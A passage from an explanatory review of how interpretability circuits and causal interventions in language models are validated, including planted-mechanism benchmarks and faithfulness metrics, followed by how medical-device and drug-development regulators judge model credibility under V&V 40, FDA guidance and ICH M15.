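| Input 1, with units 1 and 2 patched together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the experimenter takes the combined value of units 1 and 2 from the run on input 5 and inserts it into the run on input 1. The combined value rises from 1 to 5, and the patch divides the increase of 4 equally between the two units. The output becomes 5, as if these units carried the number. In normal operation, however, only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 is always zero. The patch changes the output because it uses the variation in unit 1 to make unit 2 nonzero.

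The same thing appears to happen in GPT-2 small. An automatic search found a direction in the layer 8 multilayer perceptron that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching this direction removed an average of 46.7% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names, but patching the whole layer increased the difference by 8%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part of it that cannot affect the output and patching again. If the effect mostly disappears, they suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues point out that unit 3, which does carry the number, also fails this test, because the output then reaches 1.8 instead of 5. Patching the direction in GPT-2 small changed the network's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu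 and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything.

The first objection to the test is a good one. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in the three-unit example artificial, since describing the same network with different axes can swap them. The second is weaker, because several components contribute to the answer in this task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. The comparison with the whole layer still suggests that the perceptrons do not normally pass on this information. In the same study, a direction in the list of numbers passed between layers did much better, changing the answer in 74.8% of cases, and in 63.1% after the team removed the part that cannot affect the next layer's calculations.

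*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network into internal states that it does not reach on ordinary input. These shifts may be harmless, or they may activate hidden pathways that seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell the difference by planting hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes had no effect on any test prompt, but an unusual internal state could activate them. Liu and Chen could switch the routes off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

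On a task about choosing "he" or "she", common measures of how far an intervention moved the activations from their normal values did worse than guessing at identifying successes that depended on a planted route. A better check is to hold the later neurons within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

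Searches that adjust a direction until patching it works were especially vulnerable to planted routes. On the same task, when the planted routes were of the easily detected kind, 81% to 100% of the searches' successes relied mainly on them.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the better check flagged at most 0.8% of successes as suspicious. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it flagged about 30% of successes on one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions the network is known to use. The illusion therefore seems rare in ordinary experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, although the check could have missed routes that keep each neuron within its normal range.

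### "Validation is not identification"

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers make such mistakes because they do not state their assumptions. An intervention can show that something changed, but to conclude that a particular mechanism caused the change, a researcher also has to assume, for example, that the patch did not activate an otherwise inactive pathway. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions and sum up their argument as "validation is not identification". A circuit can score well on faithfulness or completeness even when the assumptions needed to identify it as the right circuit are false.

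They checked a sample of ten papers for statements of such assumptions, and none had a section devoted to them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating any assumptions, three partly did so, and two kept the score separate from the causal claim. Both of those were about ways validation fails.

Two people working independently also found no such sections in a second sample of 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of those papers used a score in place of the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

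This is modest evidence. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, and only one person classified them. For the 30, the two readers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract is unlikely to show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. Agreement between the readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 across the four questions and was lowest on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Lin and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and do not present the counts as estimates for the whole field.

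Their argument does not depend on the counts, since the toy network with three units is enough to show that a successful patch can identify the wrong location. They propose that any paper making a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if they were false. They anticipate the objection that authors would fill such sections with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions with real tests.

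Lin and Liu list three assumptions for the indirect-object circuit. The first is that the circuit includes every route by which the network finds the name, but Wang and colleagues' own completeness test counts against this. The second is that patching does not activate other routes, and Liu and Chen's low figure for GPT-2 gives this some support. The third is that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Intervening on the heads cannot settle this, because it concerns the choice of measure.

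## What a score on an interpretability benchmark shows

When researchers propose a circuit for a trained network, they have no known correct circuit to compare it with. Some benchmark designers therefore build a network around a mechanism they chose in advance and check whether a method finds it. Others take an ordinary trained network and grade circuits by their faithfulness, or by how well they match a circuit people found by hand.

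### Networks with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. Researchers can then try their methods on a network they fully understand. But compiled networks are unusual. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, and that compiled networks never pack several features into the same space, whereas trained networks probably do.

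Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to follow a chosen mechanism. The training rewards a network for meeting three requirements:

1. It gives the right answers.
2. If an experimenter takes a component with a role in the mechanism and replaces its activity with its activity on another input, the output changes as the mechanism predicts.
3. If the experimenter does the same to a component without a role, the output stays the same.

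An earlier technique left out the third requirement, and its networks did part of the computation in components that were supposed to be idle. InterpBench has 86 networks, of which 85 run small programs and one performs a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

Most methods for finding circuits score every connection by importance. Researchers can then compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen connection from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

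Testing methods on networks whose circuits are already known can reveal differences that comparison with hand-found circuits misses. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, which deletes connections one at a time, looked about as good as subnetwork probing, a rival method, when researchers compared both with hand-found circuits. It was clearly better on 16 of the networks with planted circuits (p ≈ 0.0004).

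### Grading circuits in trained networks

Mueller and colleagues included one planted network in MIB, but mostly used four trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The circuit tasks are indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness ratio of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

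CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when every circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole network does.

These are some of the results for the indirect-object task:

| Method | Planted network (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) |
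|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each connection's signal in turn and measure the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate those effects from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Average several gradient estimates along the way from one activation to another | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Compare activations without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The CMD formula gives small circuits very little weight. Suppose a method's circuits recover none of the model's behaviour when they keep 2% of its connections or fewer, all of it when they keep 5% or more, and a steadily rising share in between. Its CMD is then about 0.02 + 0.03/2 = 0.035, which looks nearly perfect. The hand-found indirect-object circuit keeps about 3% of GPT-2 small's connections, so a method could get an excellent score without finding a working circuit of that size.

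Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which three teams entered eight new methods for finding circuits. On the indirect-object task, the best entries brought CMD down to 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen. One team combined the scores of several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small. Exact patching had scored 2.30, and the best earlier gradient method 1.85. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the network did, so they were not close copies of it. The published results give no planted-network score for any of the new methods, so it remains open whether they are better at finding a true mechanism.

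Some hand-found circuits are more reliable references than others. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several by replacing all activity outside the circuit with activity from other prompts. The indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the full network 99% of the time, but a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions did so only 34% of the time. A method could recover that second circuit perfectly and still give a poor account of the network's behaviour.

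### From test networks to real ones

Suppose a method finds the planted circuit in every test network. This result justifies trusting the circuit it finds in a real language model only if the test networks resemble that model in every respect that affects whether the method works.

Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence for the premise. The weights of their planted networks are distributed like those of ordinarily trained networks. They also applied Conmy and colleagues' algorithm to compiled, planted and ordinarily trained networks for the same tasks, disabled whatever the algorithm rejected, and measured accuracy. The planted networks matched the trained networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks did. This shows that planted networks are more realistic than compiled ones, at least when they are small and do a single task.

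But the third training requirement penalises any effect from components outside the circuit, so a planted network should have no backup heads that can take over. GPT-2 small does have backup heads, and they are one of the main reasons its circuits are hard to find.

The planted networks also have unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they met the requirements perfectly. The small gradients may be why some gradient-based methods did badly on these networks. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't give faithful results on a large language model. That is a reasonable default, but it depends on the same premise that the test networks resemble the language model, since a method can fail because of a quirk of the test network.

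MIB gives another reason for doubt. Replacing each connection's signal in turn was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the planted network. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. One planted network is also a small sample. Still, choosing a method by its score on that network would have meant rejecting the one that did best on GPT-2 small.

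Geng and colleagues compared the two kinds of network more directly. They took pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method and scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its probabilities matched the network's. They then used fresh prompts to see which circuit gave the network's answer more often, or, on a task about comparing years, a correct answer. In some pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse:

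| What replaced the signals outside the circuit | Trained language models | Planted networks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from another prompt | 18.0% of pairs | 8.7% |
| Average activity | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

So the faithfulness score was a worse guide in trained networks than in planted ones, although the tasks and circuits also differed between the two groups. Most of the mistakes were small. When the replacement activity came from another prompt, choosing the more faithful circuit of a misranked pair meant a loss of one or two percentage points in the trained networks. Geng and colleagues always used this kind of replacement for the fresh prompts, which probably explains part of the higher misranking rates for averages and zeros.

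They think misranking occurs because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. They sorted the outside signals into groups and, for 100 misranked pairs, tried restoring sets of between about 5% and 80% of the groups to their normal values. For 96 pairs, at least one set reversed the ranking, including on fresh prompts, and for 60 pairs a set of the smallest size did so. Because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, this shows that the outside signals can determine the ranking, but not that they are the usual cause of misranking.

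Their fresh-prompt test itself measures only behaviour. On nine of the ten planted networks they used, circuits found by a gradient method reproduced the network's answers slightly better, on average, than the planted circuit of the same size. Choosing the circuit that best reproduced the answers would therefore have meant rejecting the planted circuit on those nine networks, even though it was the true one.

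Planted networks are still useful for exposing methods that fail. On one such network, circuits found with a simple gradient estimate gave the network's answer only 26% of the time on average, while an improved version of the same method reached 100%. Without such tests, researchers could keep using the weaker version and attribute the poor circuits to the network.

### When measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They study explanations that pick out the important parts of an input, such as a few words of a text. If s is the probability the network gives to its answer, two common measures are:

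- **Sufficiency:** s(whole text) − s(chosen words only). Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness:** s(whole text) − s(text without the chosen words). Higher is better.

Suppose a network reads the film review "Superb cast, great music, never dull" and judges it positive. One explanation says that the important word is "superb", and another says that it is "never". With invented probabilities:

| | "superb" | "never" |
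|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chosen word only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Review without the chosen word | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | **0.05** | 0.45 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.02 | **0.55** |

"Superb" scores higher than "never" on sufficiency because "superb" is positive by itself, while "never" means little alone. "Superb" scores lower on comprehensiveness because "great" can still make the review positive when "superb" is removed, whereas removing "never" leaves the film described as dull.

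Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken. The explanation "The important word is 'superb'" could mean that the word is enough to produce the network's answer or that the answer depends on it, and each measure tests one of these claims. More accurate measurement can't settle which claim was intended.

The choice can affect which reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. In the United States, lenders must state the principal reasons for a rejection. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that Wells Fargo researchers proposed splits the joint effect equally, so each of the first two factors gets 2, and a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit history alone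 would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

Shanklin and colleagues consider only changes to a network's input, but people who grade circuits face similar choices. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size, because they leave out heads that work against the right answer, and another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9. The first method scores better on CPR (1.3 to 0.9) but worse on CMD (0.3 to 0.1), where lower is better.

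A circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged over prompts. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and a circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the network's gives 4.1/4.1, or 1, a perfect score. Taking each prompt separately gives ratios of 0.9 and 5, which differ from 1 by an average of 2.05. Prompts with a tiny denominator produce huge errors that reveal little about the circuit, so *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends using totals. But totals also let opposite errors cancel, as they do here. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the ratio is unstable for circuits that explain the answer to a single question from a general dataset, and proposes a different measure.

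Researchers also differ in whether they test a circuit with every connection that leaves a chosen component or only the connections that the search selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A reader who doesn't know which test a paper used can't tell whether its circuit works without the extra connections.

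### Optimising a circuit for its score

Researchers often use faithfulness both to search for a circuit and to grade it. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small and rewarded it for increasing

w(1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f).

Here K is the number of candidate connections, k is the number the agent has kept, f is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target faithfulness. The reward does not depend on what the components do. Because the weight λ on missing the target is much larger than the weight w on size, the agent does best by cutting as many connections as it can while keeping faithfulness at or above τ.

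Khadka recognised that the agent might find circuits that merely exploit the reward, and checked for this on seven behaviours outside the training set. Removing each circuit reduced the behaviour to roughly zero. Random sets of the same number of connections were completely unfaithful. For the six behaviours with known components, the circuits contained 42 of the 44 components.

These checks could have exposed a worthless circuit, but they are easier to pass than they sound:

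- **Necessity.** Removing a circuit can destroy a behaviour even if the circuit is one of several that can produce it. Chen and colleagues' indirect-object circuits, some of which barely overlap, passed this check too.
- **Random circuits of equal size.** In MIB, random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, which is the score they would get if they recovered nothing even with half of the network's connections. Almost any connected path from input to output should do better. A harder comparison is with a good circuit in which researchers have exchanged some of the connections, as Geng and colleagues did.
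- **Known components.** Khadka's circuits for these behaviours have 480 to 1,175 connections, so they could touch most of the network's 144 attention heads. Finding seven known heads among them means little unless the circuit leaves most of the others out.

Another check is to repeat the search with new random seeds or different examples. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that most runs select. One team in the 2025 competition resampled its examples and discarded connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and its circuits had some of the lowest CMD scores. Repeating the search helps remove connections that a single run selected by chance, but it doesn't correct a bias in the method.

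Held-out prompts are a stronger check if they differ in more than the names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested indirect-object circuits that kept 5% of GPT-2 small's connections. A gradient method found one of these circuits using ordinary prompts with two people. Its faithfulness was 0.07 on prompts of that kind, −0.41 on prompts with filler and −0.62 on prompts with three people. The circuit was already poor on the ordinary prompts, but testing it only on those would not have shown how much worse it could get.

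The prompts should also include some that the network gets wrong, since a faithful circuit makes the same mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that circuits found by hand, and most found by automatic methods, preserve the network's correct answers much better than its errors.

The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports the result of each check separately because the results can disagree. A single combined score would hide a failure on one check if the others succeeded.

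Searches for concepts inside a network carry the same risk. In another part of MIB, researchers propose a step in the network's reasoning, such as carrying the one in addition, and look for the activations that represent it. They score the match by interchange intervention accuracy, as Méloux and colleagues did for the XOR network. The most successful method in the original study adjusts its directions to maximise this score. It did much better than sparse autoencoders, which were no better than ordinary neurons. However, no method found more than weak evidence of carrying the one.

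In the 2025 competition, a more flexible version of the method raised the average score for locating a city's continent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 83%. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible may construct the concept instead of finding it in the network. A simpler version scored 84%, so the extra flexibility was not needed in this case.

### Checking the intermediate steps

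Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that an explanation should satisfy at every step. They divide the network into stages and write the explanation as a program with the same number of stages. One translation turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another turns symbols back into activations. For each stage, researchers make four checks:

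1. Run the program from the start to the end of that stage. Its symbols should match those read from the network.
2. Give the program the symbols read from the network just before the stage, and run that stage alone. The symbols should match again.
3. Replace everything in the network up to the end of that stage with the program, and let the network finish. Its answer should stay the same.
4. Replace only that stage. The answer should stay the same.

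The error rate ε is the share of inputs that fail a check. Checking each stage separately isn't enough, because errors accumulate across stages. If each of ten stages independently goes wrong on 5% of inputs, at least one goes wrong on about 40% of inputs (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small network that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the formula true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 choices. The network was 99.76% accurate. According to their explanation, the first half of the network gathers the variables into clauses. In the second half, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular choices make true, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of them is active.

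They described the neurons in two ways. The simple description lists the choices that activate each neuron. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent choices that make a neuron less active when satisfied.

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Changes the network's answer when it replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% of formulas | **0.3%** |
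| Decision trees | **18.2%** | 1.3% |

The decision trees describe the neurons more accurately than the simple lists do, but replacing neurons with the lists changes fewer answers. A researcher who looked only at the answers would therefore choose the lists, even though they are more often wrong about the mechanism. Many mistakes about individual neurons do not affect the output, because one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable". The low error rates in the last column also depend on writing an especially strong activation into each active neuron. Without this, the replacements changed 13.5% and 24.9% of the answers.

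The second case was a network that adds numbers modulo 113. Palumbo and colleagues checked an earlier explanation based on waves, and it matched the network perfectly at every stage. But the explanation uses continuous numbers, so they had to decide when two of them count as equal. For the middle stage, they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, the explanation failed for every input. They acknowledge that the looser definition ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but also makes the check of the middle stage much more like a check of the output.

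The axioms don't guarantee a unique explanation either. In the two-neuron XOR network, neuron 1 can be read as OR or as XOR, and both readings pass all four checks without error if both neurons belong to one stage. To test the XOR reading, the researcher sets the two neurons to 1 and 0 for "true" and to 0 and 0 for "false", and the output is always right. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

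### An auditing checklist

Two peer-reviewed studies once gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour, and a third found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them impossible to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this case to argue for shared standards that outsiders could apply. They suggest checks such as these:

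| Possible problem | What an auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| The explanation fails beyond the data used to develop it | Tests on altered inputs and on different kinds of held-out data |
| The researchers chose favourable examples | Results on random or complete data, including failures |
| The method gives convincing results on anything | A test on a meaningless baseline, such as a network with random weights |
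| The evidence is only a correlation | Interventions on the network |
| The result depends on how the researchers altered the prompt | Several kinds of alteration, with the variation reported |

Lan and colleagues present these five checks as a starting point that the research community should refine, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The checks would catch many of the weak circuits described above, including those that work only on one type of prompt. But none of them requires researchers to search for a different explanation that scores equally well, so a circuit could pass all five even if many other explanations score just as well.

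## Judging a model for a stated use

Lan and colleagues' five checks are the same whatever people plan to do with an explanation, even though a company deciding whether a system is safe needs much stronger evidence than a researcher looking for an interesting hypothesis. Engineers who simulate medical devices had a similar problem. They knew many ways to test a model but had no agreed way to decide how much testing was enough.

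In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that replaces the question "is the model valid?" with "is it credible for this use?" The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its 2023 guidance for device manufacturers on the standard, and an international guideline for drug developers, ICH M15, followed in January 2026.

*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, 2024) defines credibility as trust in a model's predictions, based on all the available evidence. The same model can therefore be credible enough for one decision but not for another.

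### How V&V 40 works

Other standards already covered how to test a simulation. In the early slides ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, the engineers who were drafting V&V 40 said they wanted to settle "how much" testing a model needs. The procedure goes like this:

1. State the question of interest, which is the question about the world that the model will help to answer.
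2. State the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question. This includes what other evidence will be available.
3. Rate the model influence, which is the weight the model's results will carry compared with the other evidence.
4. Rate the consequence of a wrong decision, from a minor inconvenience to a patient's death.
5. Combine the two ratings into a model risk.
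6. Use the model risk to set credibility goals, which are targets for how rigorous each part of the testing should be.
7. Do the testing and judge whether the evidence is good enough for the context of use.

According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the central principle is that the credibility a model needs should be in proportion to the model risk.

To set the goals, engineers divide credibility into factors and describe several grades of rigour for each. One factor is how carefully they compare the simulation's output with an experiment. In ASME's early slides, the lowest grade is to compare them by eye, and the next is to calculate the difference. The third grade allows for the uncertainty in either the simulation or the experiment, and the highest allows for the uncertainty in both.

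### The FDA's nine steps

V&V 40 assumes that engineers can compare their model with a well-controlled laboratory test. This works for a metal plate but often not for a patient. The FDA therefore extended the approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance covers mechanistic models and others based on scientific principles, but not machine learning.

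The manufacturer begins with the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk. The remaining six steps are:

4. Choose which kinds of credibility evidence to collect.
5. For each kind, list the relevant factors, define grades of rigour and pick a target grade that suits the risk.
6. Explain in advance why the planned evidence would be enough if the results come out as expected. The FDA recommends showing it the plan at this point.
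7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the evidence actually obtained is enough.
9. Write a report on the model's credibility, separate from the results of the simulation.

Pathmanathan (2024), in a presentation with the same title as the guidance, lists eight kinds of evidence for step 4:

| Kind of evidence | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | Checking that the software solves the equations correctly |
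| 2. Model calibration | Showing how well the model fits the data used to set its parameters |
| 3. Bench test validation | Comparing the model with independent laboratory tests |
| 4. In vivo validation | Comparing it with independent data from animals or patients |
| 5. Population-based validation | Comparing a range of simulated patients with statistics from a real population |
| 6. Emergent model behaviour | Showing that the model reproduces known phenomena that nobody programmed into it |
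| 7. Model plausibility | Giving reasons to accept the equations and assumptions |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty | Estimating numerical errors and uncertainty under the conditions of the intended use |

A good fit to calibration data is therefore evidence, but it does not count as validation. In the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance, Pathmanathan said that such a fit can sometimes support a model's credibility, often as a complement to validation. The FDA does not rank the eight kinds of evidence. It recommends evidence that the code and calculations are right, plus either validation or other evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour. Calibration is one of the listed alternatives, so a manufacturer could try to do without independent validation, but would have to convince the FDA that the evidence was adequate.

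### An implant with and without fatigue tests

The FDA's main example is a metal implant that might crack after many cycles of loading. The question of interest is whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads (forces directed towards or away from its centre) it is likely to meet. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. In the stated context of use, the manufacturer combines a simulation of the stresses with physical fatigue tests.

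Suppose a manufacturer wants to skip the fatigue tests and rely on the same simulation alone. The FDA gives no ratings for either version, so the ratings below are illustrative. They assume that a fracture could seriously injure the patient.

| | Simulation plus fatigue tests | Simulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
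| Samples tested to validate the simulation | Several | Enough for statistical conclusions |

The consequence is the same in both columns because it depends only on the question. A broken implant injures the patient just as badly whether or not the manufacturer also ran physical tests. But those tests can reveal errors in the simulation, which makes the errors less likely to lead to a wrong decision.

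If the manufacturer relies on the simulation alone, it still has to validate the simulation against physical tests, perhaps of an earlier design, and needs more samples than before. But it does not run a fatigue test on the implant that patients will receive.

The manufacturer also has to consider how close the predictions come to a safety limit. Engineers express this as a safety factor, the stress the metal can endure divided by the stress it will experience. Suppose the true stress is 10% higher than the simulation predicts. An implant with a predicted safety factor of 3 then has a true factor of about 2.7 and is still safe, but one with a predicted factor of 1.05 has a true factor of about 0.95 and may crack. Whether a 10% error is acceptable depends on the design, so no single accuracy score can show that a simulation is good enough.

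Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, carried out a similar comparison on a real device, a titanium plate that surgeons use to fix a broken rib. They used one simulation of how the plate bends in two ways:

- **As the only evidence.** The question was whether changing the number of screw holes would weaken the plate. They rated the model influence high and the consequence of a wrong decision medium, which made the model risk medium-high.
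- **As supporting evidence.** The question was whether the simulation could predict the performance of plates with new curved shapes, which they would also test in the laboratory. They rated both influence and consequence medium, so the model risk was medium.

The lower-risk use needed less rigorous testing in principle, but Park and Lee did the more rigorous testing once and applied it to both uses. Only the acceptance criterion depended on the use. For the curved plates, they accepted errors of up to 10%. Using the same testing for both is sensible when the more rigorous testing is feasible, but the study therefore doesn't show how much work a lower rating would save.

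The simulation agreed with the laboratory bending tests to within 5%. It also predicted that changing the number of holes would alter the plate's performance by less than 0.2%, but Park and Lee did no physical tests on the modified plates, which they acknowledge would provide complementary evidence. They aimed for at least the middle grade on every factor with three grades and at least the third on every factor with four. But they examined only one test condition, so two of the 23 factors got the lowest grade.

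At the FDA webinar, someone asked whether simulation could entirely replace clinical testing for devices in class III, the highest-risk class in the United States. Finn Donaldson, who leads a review team at the agency, said it could in theory, but doing so would be quite challenging in practice.

### M15 and drug development

Drug developers use models to choose doses, plan trials and predict how a drug will behave in patients they have not yet studied. *Development of best practices in physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling* describes an earlier FDA proposal to adapt the device framework for some of these models. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, then wrote the M15 guideline for drug development in general.

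ICH's regulatory members adopted M15 on 29 January 2026. The FDA published *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) as nonbinding guidance in June, and the EMA's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect on 23 July. Unlike the device guidance, M15 also covers statistical and machine-learning models.

A developer fills in a table with the question of interest and the context of use. The developer also rates model influence, the consequence of a wrong decision and model risk as low, medium or high, and must justify each rating. The risk is low if influence and consequence are both low, and high if both are high. If they differ, the higher one may determine the risk. M15 adds a rating for model impact, which is how far the developer's approach departs from what regulators normally expect. A developer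 who wants to replace a standard trial with a simulation would presumably get a high rating.

The developer also has to state technical criteria for judging the model and its results. One criterion might be that the predicted average drug concentration is within 20% of the measured one in a new group of patients. M15 recommends writing these criteria into an analysis plan, normally before anyone opens the data or runs the analysis. Developers may change the plan later, but they have to justify the changes in their report. This makes it harder to look at the results first and then choose a standard the model happens to meet.

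The FDA generally encourages testing a model on independent data, which M15 calls external validation, and considers it essential in some cases, depending on the question, the context of use and the risk.

M15 also covers the mechanism, stating that, where relevant, the "model structure and parameters should be consistent with the available knowledge" about the drug, the body and the disease. This can help where blood tests cannot, as in the example where either one or two liver enzymes might remove the drug. If laboratory studies have found both enzymes in the liver, a one-enzyme model conflicts with existing knowledge, and the developer has to explain why the simplification is acceptable.

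Prior knowledge can therefore rule out a mechanism that fits the data perfectly. But it is only as reliable as the science behind it, and several structures may be consistent with what scientists know.

Finally, a team from several disciplines decides whether the model's results count as evidence for the question of interest. A technically sound model can still fail at this point. *An industry perspective on current QSP trends in drug development* explains that regulators have to weigh benefits and risks to patients, so the model has to be valid for the specific decision it supports.

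### A model of breathing

In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) applied the full device framework to a model of a patient connected to a ventilator, and the evidence was mixed. The model simulates lung mechanics, the exchange of oxygen and carbon dioxide, the brain's control of breathing, and the ventilator.

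The model is intended for testing software that gradually reduces a ventilator's support until the patient can breathe alone. Developers would try the software on simulated patients before any real ones. The team assessed whether the model would be good enough for such a trial, but did not run one.

Hennigs and colleagues rated the model influence medium because developers would also have laboratory, animal and clinical evidence. They rated the consequence of a wrong decision low because alarms, doctors and later tests would protect patients from a mistake. The model risk was therefore medium-low.

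The team decided to accept a result if it lay within a 90% confidence interval or if the average error was no more than 10%. Where neither criterion applied, a well-reasoned justification would do. They then graded each piece of evidence on several factors, from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good, available only for some factors), and took the average:

| Evidence | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gas exchange, control of breathing, and breaths out of step with the ventilator (five tests) | Published data | 1.80–2.00 |
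| Lung mechanics in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Patient measurements | 2.25 |
| Breathing of individual patients | Measurements from four patients | 1.58 |
| Plausibility of the equations and behaviour | Literature and expert opinion | 3.29 |
| Emergent behaviour | Literature and expert opinion | 2.67 |

The nine test scores average 2.15. In one example of emergent behaviour, air stays trapped in the lungs when a simulated patient breathes quickly through narrowed airways. This also happens in real patients, and no equation in the model specifies it.

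The test on individual patients has the lowest score, largely because it included only four, but it provides some of the most informative evidence. The team calibrated the model on one part of a patient's record, froze the parameters, and predicted a later part. For the patient used as the main example, the typical error in lung volume was 41.5 millilitres, compared with 130.9 before calibration. For another patient, whose ventilator had a pressure setting changed during the test period, it was 117.6 millilitres. Weaning software also changes ventilator settings, though it adjusts a different pressure, so this larger error may be a better guide to the model's accuracy in the intended use.

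Hennigs and colleagues also scored how applicable the evidence is to the intended use. The overall score was 2.5 out of 3, which they call good, and calibration scored the full 3.0. The calibration score means that the data are relevant, not that they are strong evidence, and a reader who sees only the number could easily confuse the two. The calculation has no separate score for validation on individual patients.

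They conclude that the model is fit for its medium-low-risk purpose, but they would want more patients, a more varied population and independent external validation before anyone used it for a more consequential decision. They had also not finished checking the code. Without that check, nobody can tell whether a mismatch comes from the model or a programming error, and an error could also produce a match by accident. The team therefore treats its results as conditional and says the checks must be complete before anyone uses the model in a regulatory submission.

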